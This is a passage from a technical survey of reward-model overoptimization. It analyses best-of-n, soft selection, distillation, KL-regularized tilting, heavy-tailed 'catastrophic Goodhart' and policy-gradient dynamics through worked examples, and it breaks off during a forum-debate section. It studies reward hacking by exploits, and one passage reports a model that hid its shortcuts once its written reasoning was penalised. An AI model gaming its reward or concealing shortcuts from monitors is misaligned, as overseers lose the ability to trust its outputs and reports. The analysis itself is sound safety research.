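In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how poorly a selection method can perform when all we know about the reward model is its mean squared error on the base model's outputs, ε² = E[X²]. They define a method's regret as the amount by which the average quality of its outputs falls short of that of some distribution π* of good outputs.

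Regret depends on how readily the base model produces those good outputs. Huang and colleagues measure this by the coverage coefficient C, the average of π*(y)/π0(y) over outputs drawn from π*. C is large when the base model rarely produces good outputs. For example, if a share p of the base model's answers are correct, and π* is the base model restricted to those answers, then C = 1/p.

If true quality lies between 0 and R and n is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

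R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √n·ε.

The first term covers the risk that none of the n draws is good, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term follows from the cap, since selection makes no output more than n times as likely. The average of X² after selection is therefore at most nε², so the average size of the error is at most √n·ε.

The bound can be very loose. In the rare-exploit example, suppose the exploit scores 5, so that its error is 10 and ε² is 0.1. For n = 10, 100 and 1,000, the bound on the average error is 1.0, 3.2 and 10, while the actual averages are 0.10, 0.95 and 6.3.

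When n is chosen to balance the two terms, regret scales as ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot guarantee a better rate under this measure of coverage, while the limit for any method scales as ε. With ε = 0.001 and constants ignored, the two regrets are 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n reaches the ε rate when the largest ratio π*(y)/π0(y), and not just the average one, is moderate.

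Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can fail when n is large. For any n, there is a combination of base model, proxy and true quality for which regret is at least about √n·ε. The bad case can differ for each n, so the theorem does not imply that every imperfect reward model eventually makes quality decline as n grows. For example, a reward model can have a large squared error and still rank every output correctly.

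Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the weight

w(u) = max(0, (u − λ)/γ),

where γ sets how cautious the method is and λ makes the weights average 1. This weight maximizes the average proxy score minus γ times the χ² divergence, which is half the base-model average of (π/π0 − 1)². Because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, it discourages concentrating on a few outputs more strongly than KL does. The algorithm estimates λ from n samples and then accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its weight.

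This is still a score-only reweighting, so it cannot improve the average quality at any given score. But γ limits the weights however many samples one draws, so more samples bring the algorithm closer to its target distribution without adding selection pressure. With γ = ε/√C, it achieves the best possible rate, though ε and C are usually unknown.

A worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure better results in every case. In the rare-exploit example, with the exploit scored at 5, the best choice of γ gives an average quality of about 1.60, compared with 1.90 for best-of-50. This is because the weight rises with the score, so the exploit is more likely to be selected the further it scores above the rest, whereas best-of-n ignores the margin.

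Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per prompt and compared best-of-n with InferenceTimePessimism on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In one test, the small model Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems, and a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was used to select among its answers. Best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%.

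Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the new method because it used the best γ for each setting while n stayed at 8,192. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because answers are simply right or wrong. In that case, the average and largest coverage ratios are equal for the ideal distribution, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

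### How quality changes as n grows

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways average quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

Wahi gives an example of the last case. It keeps the base model and true qualities of the five-output example but uses a second proxy that scores output a highest, although a is the most common and least valuable output. Average quality drops from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two and 0.10 with three. There is no safe initial range because output a already makes up half of the base model's outputs.

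Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that these four shapes are the only ones, for any bounded measure of true quality. As stated, it is false. Suppose quality at percentile q is

M(q) = 1 + q − q¹⁰ + q¹⁰⁰⁰.

Under best-of-n, the average of qᵏ is n/(n + k), so average quality is 1 + n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 1000). It rises to 1.52 at n = 3, falls to 1.17 at around n = 90, and then climbs towards 2. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that varies with n.

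Average quality, as a function of n, still has no more turning points than M. This follows from applying the same theorem to the derivative of average quality with respect to n, which is the integral of M′(q)·(−ln q)·qⁿ. If quality along the proxy's ranking has a single peak, average quality turns at most once as n grows. The counterexample has two turns because M falls above the 77th percentile and then recovers in the top 0.5%.

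The paper's rule for telling the four shapes apart also fails. It predicts that average quality will rise and then fall whenever M slopes up at the very bottom of the ranking and down at the very top. M(q) = 5 + q − 5q² meets that condition, but average quality drops from 3.83 at n = 1 to 3.17 at n = 2 and never recovers. M slopes up only in the bottom tenth of the ranking, where even a single draw lands just 10% of the time.

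Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, looks for the best n using a calibration sample that has both proxy scores and trusted quality labels. It solves for the n at which the derivative of average quality with respect to n is zero. At that n, quality has zero covariance with the logarithm of the proxy-score percentile among the selected outputs, so moving further up the ranking no longer helps on average. If average quality has several turning points, the solution could be a minimum. Computing average quality for every n with OpenAI's estimator avoids this problem and needs the same data.

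Calibration works only if the sample includes the flaws that matter. In the rare-exploit example, a sample of 1,000 labelled outputs has a 37% chance of containing no exploits. The estimated quality would then keep rising with n.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested a tuned, softened form of selection on 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt, using a proxy that they had deliberately made wrong at the top of the ranking. When the proxy was wrong for only the top 5%, their method improved quality by about 10% over best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. They then trained small reward models on preferences labelled by a larger one, which served as the measure of true quality. Tuning found the peak in true quality when overoptimization appeared, but the best setting was no selection when the proxy disagreed with true quality from the start.

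### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and returns one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(U/β). A temperature β near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives the base model. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, derive the resulting weight:

w(u) = exp(u/β) · E[ n / (exp(u/β) + exp(U₁/β) + … + exp(Uₙ₋₁/β)) ],

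where U₁ to Uₙ₋₁ are the scores of the other draws. The only property of the output in this expression is its own score, so soft best-of-n also acts as conditioning. The cap of n still applies. Ranks alone no longer determine the result, however, because the exponential depends on the gaps between scores.

As n grows, the sum in the denominator settles near its average, and the weight becomes proportional to exp(u/β), which is exponential tilting. Verdun and colleagues show that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. Bringing this bound down to 0.1 nats takes 14 samples at β = 0.5 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1.

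*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares soft and ordinary best-of-n when the scorer is imperfect. Its bound for ordinary best-of-n depends on the largest error on any output. Unlike the bound of Huang and colleagues, it stays finite as n grows, because the top-scoring output can be worse than the truly best one by at most twice the largest error. The bound for soft best-of-n depends on a weighted average of squared errors, which falls from the largest squared error towards the ordinary mean as β increases. A higher temperature also adds a term for failing to concentrate on good outputs.

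Under certain conditions, the soft version has the smaller upper bound, but comparing upper bounds does not prove that it performs better. Aminian and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, using a language model to judge true quality. When a weak reward model selected the replies, quality fell at large n, and softening the selection reduced the decline.

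Softening can also backfire when an exploit scores much higher than other outputs. In the rare-exploit example, with the exploit scored at 5, soft best-of-n with very large n reaches an average quality of only 0.58 at the best temperature. The exponential weighting favors the exploit heavily over an excellent ordinary output that scores 2 or 3. Tuning n as well as the temperature would raise average quality to at least 1.90, since best-of-50 is a special case of soft best-of-n.

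Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson method softens selection without using the raw scores, only their ranking. It draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples, where the Poisson mean is μ, and returns the highest-ranked one. This weights a response at percentile q by (μq + 1)·exp(μ(q − 1)), which closely matches exponential tilting of the percentile. At the same average percentile, the method's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of exponential tilting.

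### Retraining on the selected outputs

Selecting outputs when the model is used requires generating n samples for every answer. Developers can instead select during training, by generating several outputs per prompt, keeping the best and fine-tuning the model on them. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) repeats this loop with a reward model, and expert iteration does something similar, often keeping any output that passes a check. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n outputs in this way to fine-tune Llama 2.

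Best-of-n distillation aims to reproduce the whole best-of-n distribution. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution of an "anchor" model, then updates the anchor and repeats. The final model needs only one sample per answer.

With a perfect fit, the effect of repetition is easy to work out. After one round, the share of outputs scoring at most u is F(u)ⁿ. The second round takes the best of n draws from this new distribution, which gives

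(F(u)ⁿ)ⁿ = F(u)^(n²).

After t rounds the exponent is nᵗ, so t rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to best-of-nᵗ. Three rounds of best-of-10 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,000, but they take 30 samples per training prompt instead of 1,000 for each answer. Each extra round adds about ln n nats of KL divergence, or 2.3 for n = 10. After t rounds, an output can be up to nᵗ times as likely as it was originally, compared with n times after one round.

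In the rare-exploit case, three perfect rounds of best-of-10 increase the exploit's share from 0.1% to 1.0%, then 9.5%, then 63%. Average quality rises from about 0 to 1.47 and then 1.79, but falls to −1.97 after the third round, even though each round uses no more than ten candidates per prompt.

Selection with a fixed threshold does not compound in this way. After one perfect round, every output meets the threshold, so a second round changes nothing. If developers instead raise the threshold each round to keep the top tenth of the current model's outputs, three rounds leave the top 0.1% of the original distribution.

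Real training fits a neural network to a finite set of selected examples, so the result is not exact conditioning. A slight tendency to learn one kind of answer more easily compounds over several rounds. Suppose each round of fitting multiplies the odds of padding by 1.2 in the earlier example, where a sound answer and a padded one both score 0.80. Selection cannot correct this shift because the scores are equal. The odds of padding are 1.7 to 1 after three rounds and 6.2 to 1 after ten, by which point average quality at that score has fallen from 0.60 to 0.38.

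Sharing parameters across prompts can also break the cap. An exploit might be fairly common in answers to one kind of question and almost absent elsewhere. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, so it can rarely return the exploit on prompts where the base model almost never produces it. But a network trained on the selected answers may generalize the exploit to those prompts.

Finite samples have the opposite effect on rare good outputs. If a valuable kind of answer makes up one in 100,000 of the selected distribution, a training set of 10,000 answers will probably contain none. The model fitted to that set may then produce such answers even less often, which makes later rounds less likely to find them. Ordinary fine-tuning also penalizes a model only lightly for leaving some probability on rejected outputs, so the proxy score after t rounds can fall short of what best-of-nᵗ would give.

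Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes every test, is a simple check for losses of this kind. Reweighting each problem's answers by a weight that increases with the score cannot reduce the share that pass every test. Those answers have the highest possible score and therefore the largest weight, which is at least 1 because the weights average 1. Pass@k therefore cannot fall for any k.

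In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rather than by retraining on filtered samples. The score was the fraction of tests passed. On the CodeContests programming problems, pass@1 rose from 0.211 to 0.257, but pass@128 fell from 0.541 to 0.516. The trained model almost never produced some correct solutions that the original model had found occasionally. The drop in pass@128 is small, but exact conditioning on each problem would cause no drop beyond sampling noise. Retraining on selected outputs also fits one network to many problems at once, so it can cause the same kind of loss.

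## The ideal solution of KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also fits a network, so what it produces in practice depends on how training goes. But when developers add a KL penalty, the objective has an exact optimum that does not depend on any network, and this optimum is a score-only reweighting. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0).

The first term is the average proxy score. The second subtracts β points for every nat of divergence from the base model.

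### Deriving the optimum

Without the KL penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the score measured true quality perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

To find the optimum with the penalty, define

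π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β)/Z, where Z = Σ_y π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives U(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this for U in the objective, the π0 terms cancel:

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the formula also gives the shortfall of any other distribution, with one that is one nat away from π* scoring β points below the maximum. The argument requires Z to be finite. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that π* can never produce an output that has zero probability under the base model.

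This reweighting is called exponential tilting. If one output scores β points higher than another, tilting multiplies its relative odds by e, or about 2.7. With β = 0.2, Wahi's five-output example becomes:

| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | exp(U/β) | Probability after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 9.5 | 0.17 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 54.6 | 0.54 |
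| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 99.5 | 0.21 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 148.4 | 0.05 |

Average quality rises from 0.31 to 0.66. It peaks at 0.67 when β is about 0.17, then falls toward 0.10 as β approaches zero and probability concentrates on output e. Best-of-n peaked at 0.68 on the same outputs.

The weight exp(U(y)/β)/Z depends on the output only through its score, so tilting leaves the base model's distribution among outputs with a given score unchanged. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this for continuous scores. The quality curve m(u) therefore stays the same.

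The derivative of average quality with respect to 1/β is the covariance of V and U under the tilted distribution. Relaxing the penalty therefore raises average quality as long as the tilted model's higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better. A positive correlation in the base model's outputs doesn't guarantee this.

### Tilting as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues point out that π* has this form, with the base model as the prior and exp(U/β) as the likelihood.

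Their appendix specifies the evidence for the case where all scores are zero or negative and β = 1. In that case exp(U(y)) lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the probability that some event occurs when the output is y. For example, if U is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, that event is the text being inoffensive, and π* is the base model's distribution conditional on it.

The restriction to negative scores is harmless if the scores have a maximum, because subtracting a constant from all of them leaves π* unchanged. It is therefore possible to sample from π* without any training, by accepting each base-model output with probability exp((U − U_max)/β). In the five-output example, the acceptance probability is 100% for e, 37% for c and 0.7% for a. Getting one accepted output takes about nine draws on average.

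β determines how strong the evidence is. With a weak penalty, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, the update treats the evidence almost as absolute truth, while a strong penalty makes the update modest.

The Bayesian reading does not make the proxy more accurate. If a reward model overrates padding, exp(U/β) is the wrong likelihood, and even a perfect update on it gives padded responses too much probability. Korbak and colleagues say an advantage of their view is that it separates choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach a good one in training. Proxy error is a failure of the first kind.

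Bai and colleagues found that average reward during training on human feedback grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention this finding, but their account did not yet explain it. Tilting gives exactly this relationship if the base model's scores are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, tilting raises the average score by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). This may be only part of the explanation, since the formula compares optima for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed models that were still training.

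### The size of a score matters

Unlike best-of-n, tilting responds to the gaps between scores, and its weights have no cap of n.

In the rare-exploit example (one output in 1,000, with a true quality of −5), tilting with 1/β = 2 raises the average of the ordinary outputs from 0 to 2.00, close to the 2.04 that best-of-30 achieves. The table shows the results with the exploit included.

| | Exploit scores 3.5 | Exploit scores 5 |
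|---|---|---|
| Exploit's share, tilting | 13% | 75% |
| Exploit's share, best-of-30 | 3% | 3% |
| Average quality, tilting | 1.1 | −3.2 |
| Average quality, best-of-30 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Under tilting, each half point added to the exploit's score multiplies its odds by e. The exploit makes up half of all outputs once its score reaches about 4.45, and at a score of 5 it is about 750 times as likely as in the base model.

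The difference arises partly because the same β lets the distribution move further from the base model when the exploit scores higher. When the exploit scores 5, the tilted distribution is 5.1 nats from the base model, compared with 2.4 for best-of-30. But if we raise β until the two divergences match, the exploit still makes up 34% of outputs.

An example from a forum discussion has a million ordinary sentences, all equally likely, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 draws. Tilting gives it the same share when β is about 21,700, but this raises the average score of the ordinary sentences only from 50 to 50.04. Raising that average to 99 requires a β of about 1, and the model then produces almost nothing but the adversarial sentence. No value of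 β gives both a useful amount of selection and protection from the outlier.

Because tilting depends on score gaps, it also applies different amounts of pressure to different prompts. With normal scores and β = 0.5, the response distribution moves by 0.5 nats on a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 8 nats on one with a standard deviation of 2. Best-of-10 moves it by 1.4 nats on both. If the proxy's scores vary widely on some prompts because it is unreliable there, tilting applies the most pressure to those prompts.

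### Three reweightings at the same KL divergence

If the base model's scores are normally distributed, we can compare a threshold, best-of-n and tilting at equal KL divergence. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.91 nats. A threshold that keeps the top 1 in 368 outputs and tilting with β equal to 0.29 standard deviations of the score both match that divergence. The last column assumes that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, as in the standard example.

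| Method | Gain in average score (standard deviations) | Share of outputs more than 5 standard deviations above the base average | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.08 | 0.01% | 2.18 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 0.03% | 2.29 |
| Tilting | 3.44 | 6% | 2.43 |

The tilted distribution π* has the highest average proxy score of any distribution with the same KL divergence. If another had a higher average score, it would also have a higher J, and π* would not be the optimum. In the standard example, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true quality, so tilting also gives the highest average true quality at that KL divergence.

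The advantage comes partly from outputs with extremely high scores. The base model produces an output scoring more than 5 standard deviations above its average about once in 3.5 million. Tilting produces one about once in 17, because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the weight. Scores under tilting also keep their original standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.35 for best-of-1,000 and 0.28 for the threshold.

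This would be a disadvantage if the quality curve followed the straight line up to 5 standard deviations and then dropped sharply. The drop would hardly affect the threshold or best-of-1,000, but 6% of the tilted outputs would lie beyond that point. At equal KL, tilting therefore does better when the proxy remains reliable at extreme scores, but the other methods can do better when it doesn't.

### When best-of-n and tilting agree

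Several papers describe best-of-n as nearly equivalent to the KL-regularized optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a simplified language model that draws each of its m tokens independently from the same distribution. The score is a sum of bounded token scores, and the number of samples grows exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ) for some constant δ. If tilting has the same KL budget of mδ nats, the KL divergence from best-of-n to tilting, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

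The proof first shows that both methods reach the same average score per token in the limit. It then uses the fact that if any selection method stays within tilting's KL budget and its average score is within ε of tilting's, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. Because tilting is the optimum, a method with nearly the same score and KL must be similar to it.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a score that adds up over neighbouring contexts. They also find exactly when the two methods coincide for a given n, assuming continuous scores. There must be a highest possible score b, and the share of base-model outputs scoring at most u must be

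F(u) = exp((u − b)/(β(n − 1))) for u ≤ b.

With this F, the best-of-n weight n·F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ becomes n·exp((u − b)/β), which is an exponential tilt. Scores distributed according to F are most common just below the ceiling b and become exponentially rarer further down.

The logarithm of a uniform random number has this distribution, which may explain a result that Yang and colleagues found striking. They compared the two methods on single-token outputs, using the logarithms of randomly generated probabilities as scores. With more than 1,000 possible tokens, the methods differed by at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. Scores from a real reward model may not have this distribution.

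With normal scores, the difference between best-of-n and tilting at equal KL grows with n, from 0.23 nats at n = 10 to 0.68 nats at n = 1,000 and about 1.0 nats at n = 1,000,000. This is consistent with the theorems, which only imply that the difference becomes small relative to the length of the output.

A small difference per token can still produce a large difference in how often an exploit is returned. In the rare-exploit example with the exploit at 5, best-of-30 is about 1.6 nats from the tilted distribution, or 0.003 nats per token over a 500-token answer. Yet best-of-30 returns the exploit 3% of the time, and the tilted distribution returns it 75% of the time. The asymptotic results explain why the two methods often reach similar average scores, but they do not show that both are equally exposed to rare exploits.

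### When the KL penalty fails

Z is the base model's average of exp(U/β). If the scores are heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every β, so π* does not exist and the objective has no maximum. The first three theorems of Kwa and colleagues describe what becomes possible in that case.

Theorem 1 states that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, some other distribution has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a high score t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Keep the relative odds within the group above t, and within the group below it, as they were. Outputs above t then add at least about c to the average, since they occur with probability c/t and score at least t. The KL cost is roughly

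(c/t)·ln((c/t)/P(U > t)).

For a heavy tail, −ln P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Take the power law used earlier, in which the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10. The average score then rises by about 15 in every row of this table:

| Score t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
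| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the same construction raises the average by about 10, but the KL divergence stays close to 10 nats however large t is.

Theorem 2 shows that a limit on KL does limit how far the average of a light-tailed quantity can rise, and that the possible rise shrinks to zero as KL does. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed but true quality is light-tailed, a model can therefore reach an enormous proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while its average quality is no higher than the base model's. In the last row of the table, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are as good as before, and the remaining one accounts for the whole gain in score. Average quality could even fall below the base model's if the extreme outputs were bad enough.

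Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. A language model generates text one token at a time, but the score depends only on the finished text, so one can reweight complete texts and then derive the next-token probabilities that produce the reweighted distribution. The proof multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so the catastrophic solution is itself a form of conditioning.

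None of these three theorems assumes that error is independent of quality. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* calls that assumption the weakest part of the earlier result on thresholds.

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case and does need independence. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then average quality under π* grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reason is that the tilting factor splits in two:

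exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β).

Tilting by the proxy score therefore tilts quality and error separately. For a given β, average quality is the same as it would be if the proxy had no error. But tilting the error also adds to the KL divergence, so a noisy proxy gives less quality at the same KL divergence.

The theorem holds only if "light-tailed" means lighter than any exponential. With a Laplace error of scale 1, Z is infinite whenever β is 1 or less, so β can't approach zero. If V is 0 or 2 with equal probability, average quality approaches 1.76 as β falls toward 1, the same limit as with a high threshold on the score.

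Theorems 1 and 3 show only that bad solutions with a high value of J exist. Kwa and colleagues stress that other kinds of solutions also perform well, and that the outcome depends on training. They think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, which could allow quality to grow too. Training can also reinforce an exploit only after finding it, and the construction relies on outputs that the base model may produce once in a billion samples or less often.

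Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it uses an exploit and how extreme the exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the average score, but using them still takes up KL. Once the score is large, giving up some ordinary quality frees KL and lowers the score only slightly, while using the exploit less often would lower it much more. They therefore expect quality to end up close to the base model's, though their argument is informal and they don't prove it as a theorem.

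### Bounding the scores

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic case. The simplest way to bound a reward is to clip it, replacing every score above a cap with the cap. The weight is then exp(min(u, cap)/β)/Z, which still depends only on the original score.

In the forum example, clipping scores at 100 solves the problem. With β = 1, the ordinary sentences average about 99, and the adversarial sentence appears about once in 10,000 draws, as it did with the threshold. In the rare-exploit example with 1/β = 2, clipping at 3 reduces the exploit's share from 75% to about 6% and raises average quality from −3.2 to about 1.5. However, clipping also lowers the average of the ordinary outputs from 2.00 to 1.84, because tilting no longer favors higher scores among those above 3.

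Bounded scores limit both the weights and the possible gain. If all scores lie within a range of width R, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that tilting makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely. Aminian and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the average score can rise by at most R·√(KL/2), so a large gain is impossible when the divergence is close to zero. With a range of 1, for example, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.27.

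A weak penalty can remove much of this protection. With a range of 1, the largest possible weight is about 7 at β = 0.5 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The bound must also apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a bounded function to the average score and then subtracts the KL penalty. This makes the problem worse when the scores are heavy-tailed. Once the average is high enough, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the best strategy is to reduce KL with rarer and more extreme exploits. Near-optimal solutions then have almost the same average quality as the base model.

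Clipping cannot remove exploits whose scores fall below the cap. All five scores in Wahi's example lie between 0 and 1, yet tilting still concentrates on output e as β approaches zero. A cap of 0.80 would prevent this by giving c, d and e equal scores. In that limit, tilting would then keep only those three outputs, in their original proportions, as a threshold at 0.80 does, and average quality would reach 0.79. But choosing that cap requires knowing where the proxy stops being reliable.

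A cap can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1, but the raw score in those games may not be the true goal.

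## Policy-gradient training as it is actually run

Developers run a limited number of updates on a neural network, often with a weak KL penalty or none. Training may therefore stop far from the tilted optimum, and the result depends on what each update does.

### Splitting the update into quality and error

Let π_θ be the model's output distribution, where θ stands for the network's parameters. The standard policy-gradient formula, which Bagirov and colleagues derive in a more general form, gives the gradient of the average proxy score as

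g_U = E[U(y)·∇ln π_θ(y)],

averaged over the model's own outputs. The vector ∇ln π_θ(y) is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the probability of y fastest. The gradient adds up these directions, weighted by score.

Because U = V + X, the gradient is the sum of a quality gradient and an error gradient, g_U = g_V + g_X. A small step of size η along g_U changes average quality by

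η·g_V·(g_V + g_X) = η·(|g_V|² + g_V·g_X).

Quality therefore falls only if g_V·g_X < −|g_V|², or equivalently |g_X|·cos φ < −|g_V|, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The error gradient must point against the quality gradient and be longer than it. If the error gradient is twice as long, the angle must exceed 120°. If the two are perpendicular, quality makes up |g_V|²/(|g_V|² + |g_X|²) of the gain in score, which is the Gaussian fraction k with squared lengths in place of variances.

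PPO and GRPO estimate the gradient from a batch of samples. They replace each score with an advantage, which measures how much better an output did than expected. GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the average score of the samples for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. Subtracting a fixed average leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇ln π_θ averages to zero over the model's outputs. Both algorithms use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction on one batch. A KL penalty adds a gradient term that is zero at the base model, so it doesn't affect the first step.

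### When repeated steps add up to tilting

The effect of many updates is easiest to see in a lookup table, a model with one adjustable number θ_y for each output y and probabilities π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). A plain gradient step adds η·π(y)·(U(y) − Ū) to θ_y, where η is the step size, U(y) is the output's score and Ū is the current average score.

A natural-gradient step instead moves in the direction that gains the most score for a given small KL divergence. In a lookup table this cancels the factor π(y), so θ_y rises by η·(U(y) − Ū). Subtracting the same Ū everywhere changes no probability, so each step simply multiplies the probabilities by exp(ηU) and rescales them. After T steps the model is

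π_T(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(ηT·U(y)),

which is exponential tilting with β = 1/(ηT). A natural-gradient run on a lookup table therefore acts as conditioning at every point, with selection growing stronger as training continues. A KL penalty makes the run slow down and stop at the tilt for the chosen β.

Each of these steps changes average quality by about η·Cov(V, U). Quality falls only if Cov(V, X) < −Var(V), which is the earlier condition with covariances in place of products of gradients.

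Plain gradient steps keep the factor π(y), so they favour outputs that are already common. Suppose a prompt has two right answers, which score 1 and have base probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer that scores 0. Conditioning would keep the odds between the two right answers at 3 to 1. Under small plain-gradient steps, the odds reach 8 to 1 when the model is right 90% of the time and 24 to 1 when it is right 99% of the time. If the rarer answer comes from sound reasoning and the common one from a lucky guess, a smaller share of right answers will be soundly reasoned, even though both score the same.

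GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which largely removes tilting's tendency to put the most pressure on prompts whose scores vary widely. Without this division, a natural-gradient step on a prompt whose scores have standard deviation σ moves the distribution by about η²σ²/2 nats. Dividing by σ makes this about η²/2 on every prompt.

### What changes when outputs share parameters

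A language model has no separate number for each output. An update that makes one text more likely also changes the probability of others. To first order, a gradient step changes the log-probability of any output y by

Δ ln π(y) = η·E[(U(y′) − Ū)·K(y, y′)], where K(y, y′) = ∇ln π_θ(y)·∇ln π_θ(y′),

with the average taken over outputs y′ drawn from the model. K is large and positive when the parameter changes that make y′ more likely also make y more likely.

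The score of y enters only through the case y′ = y, and the model will probably never sample exactly the same long text twice. An output therefore becomes more likely when it resembles high-scoring outputs, whatever its own score. Suppose a batch contains two answers with advantages of −0.2 and +1, and K is 1 between each answer and itself and 0.6 between the two. The change in the first answer's log-probability is then proportional to −0.2 + 0.6 = +0.4, so that answer becomes more likely even though it scored below average.

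When outputs share parameters, policy-gradient training is no longer conditioning, because the average quality of outputs at a given score can change in either direction. If a hundred high-scoring answers all contain padding but are correct for a hundred different reasons, the updates towards padding reinforce each other more than the updates towards correctness do. If careful checking helps on many problems while each exploit works on only one, sharing parameters favours quality. The product g_V·g_X is the average of V(y)·X(y′)·K(y, y′) over pairs of outputs, so the network's structure, through K, helps determine whether quality and error conflict.

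A network can also learn to avoid a visible sign of a behaviour more than the behaviour itself. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that accidentally penalising a model's written reasoning reduced openly discussed shortcuts by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### A forum debate about filtering and training

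Buck (2022) argued in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seems no worse than prompting or filtering for making a model helpful. A commenter, davidad, disagreed, arguing that raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive-looking fabrication to "I don't know." In the text that a base model imitates, passages that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent and accurate. Filtering preserves that correlation, davidad argued, while training breaks it in favour of whatever raters reward.

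Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, turned the argument into an example. A model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. Each produces a normally distributed value, and the model combines them with weights that sum to 1:

truth = w_A·A + w_B·B
persuasiveness = w_A·A + w_C·C

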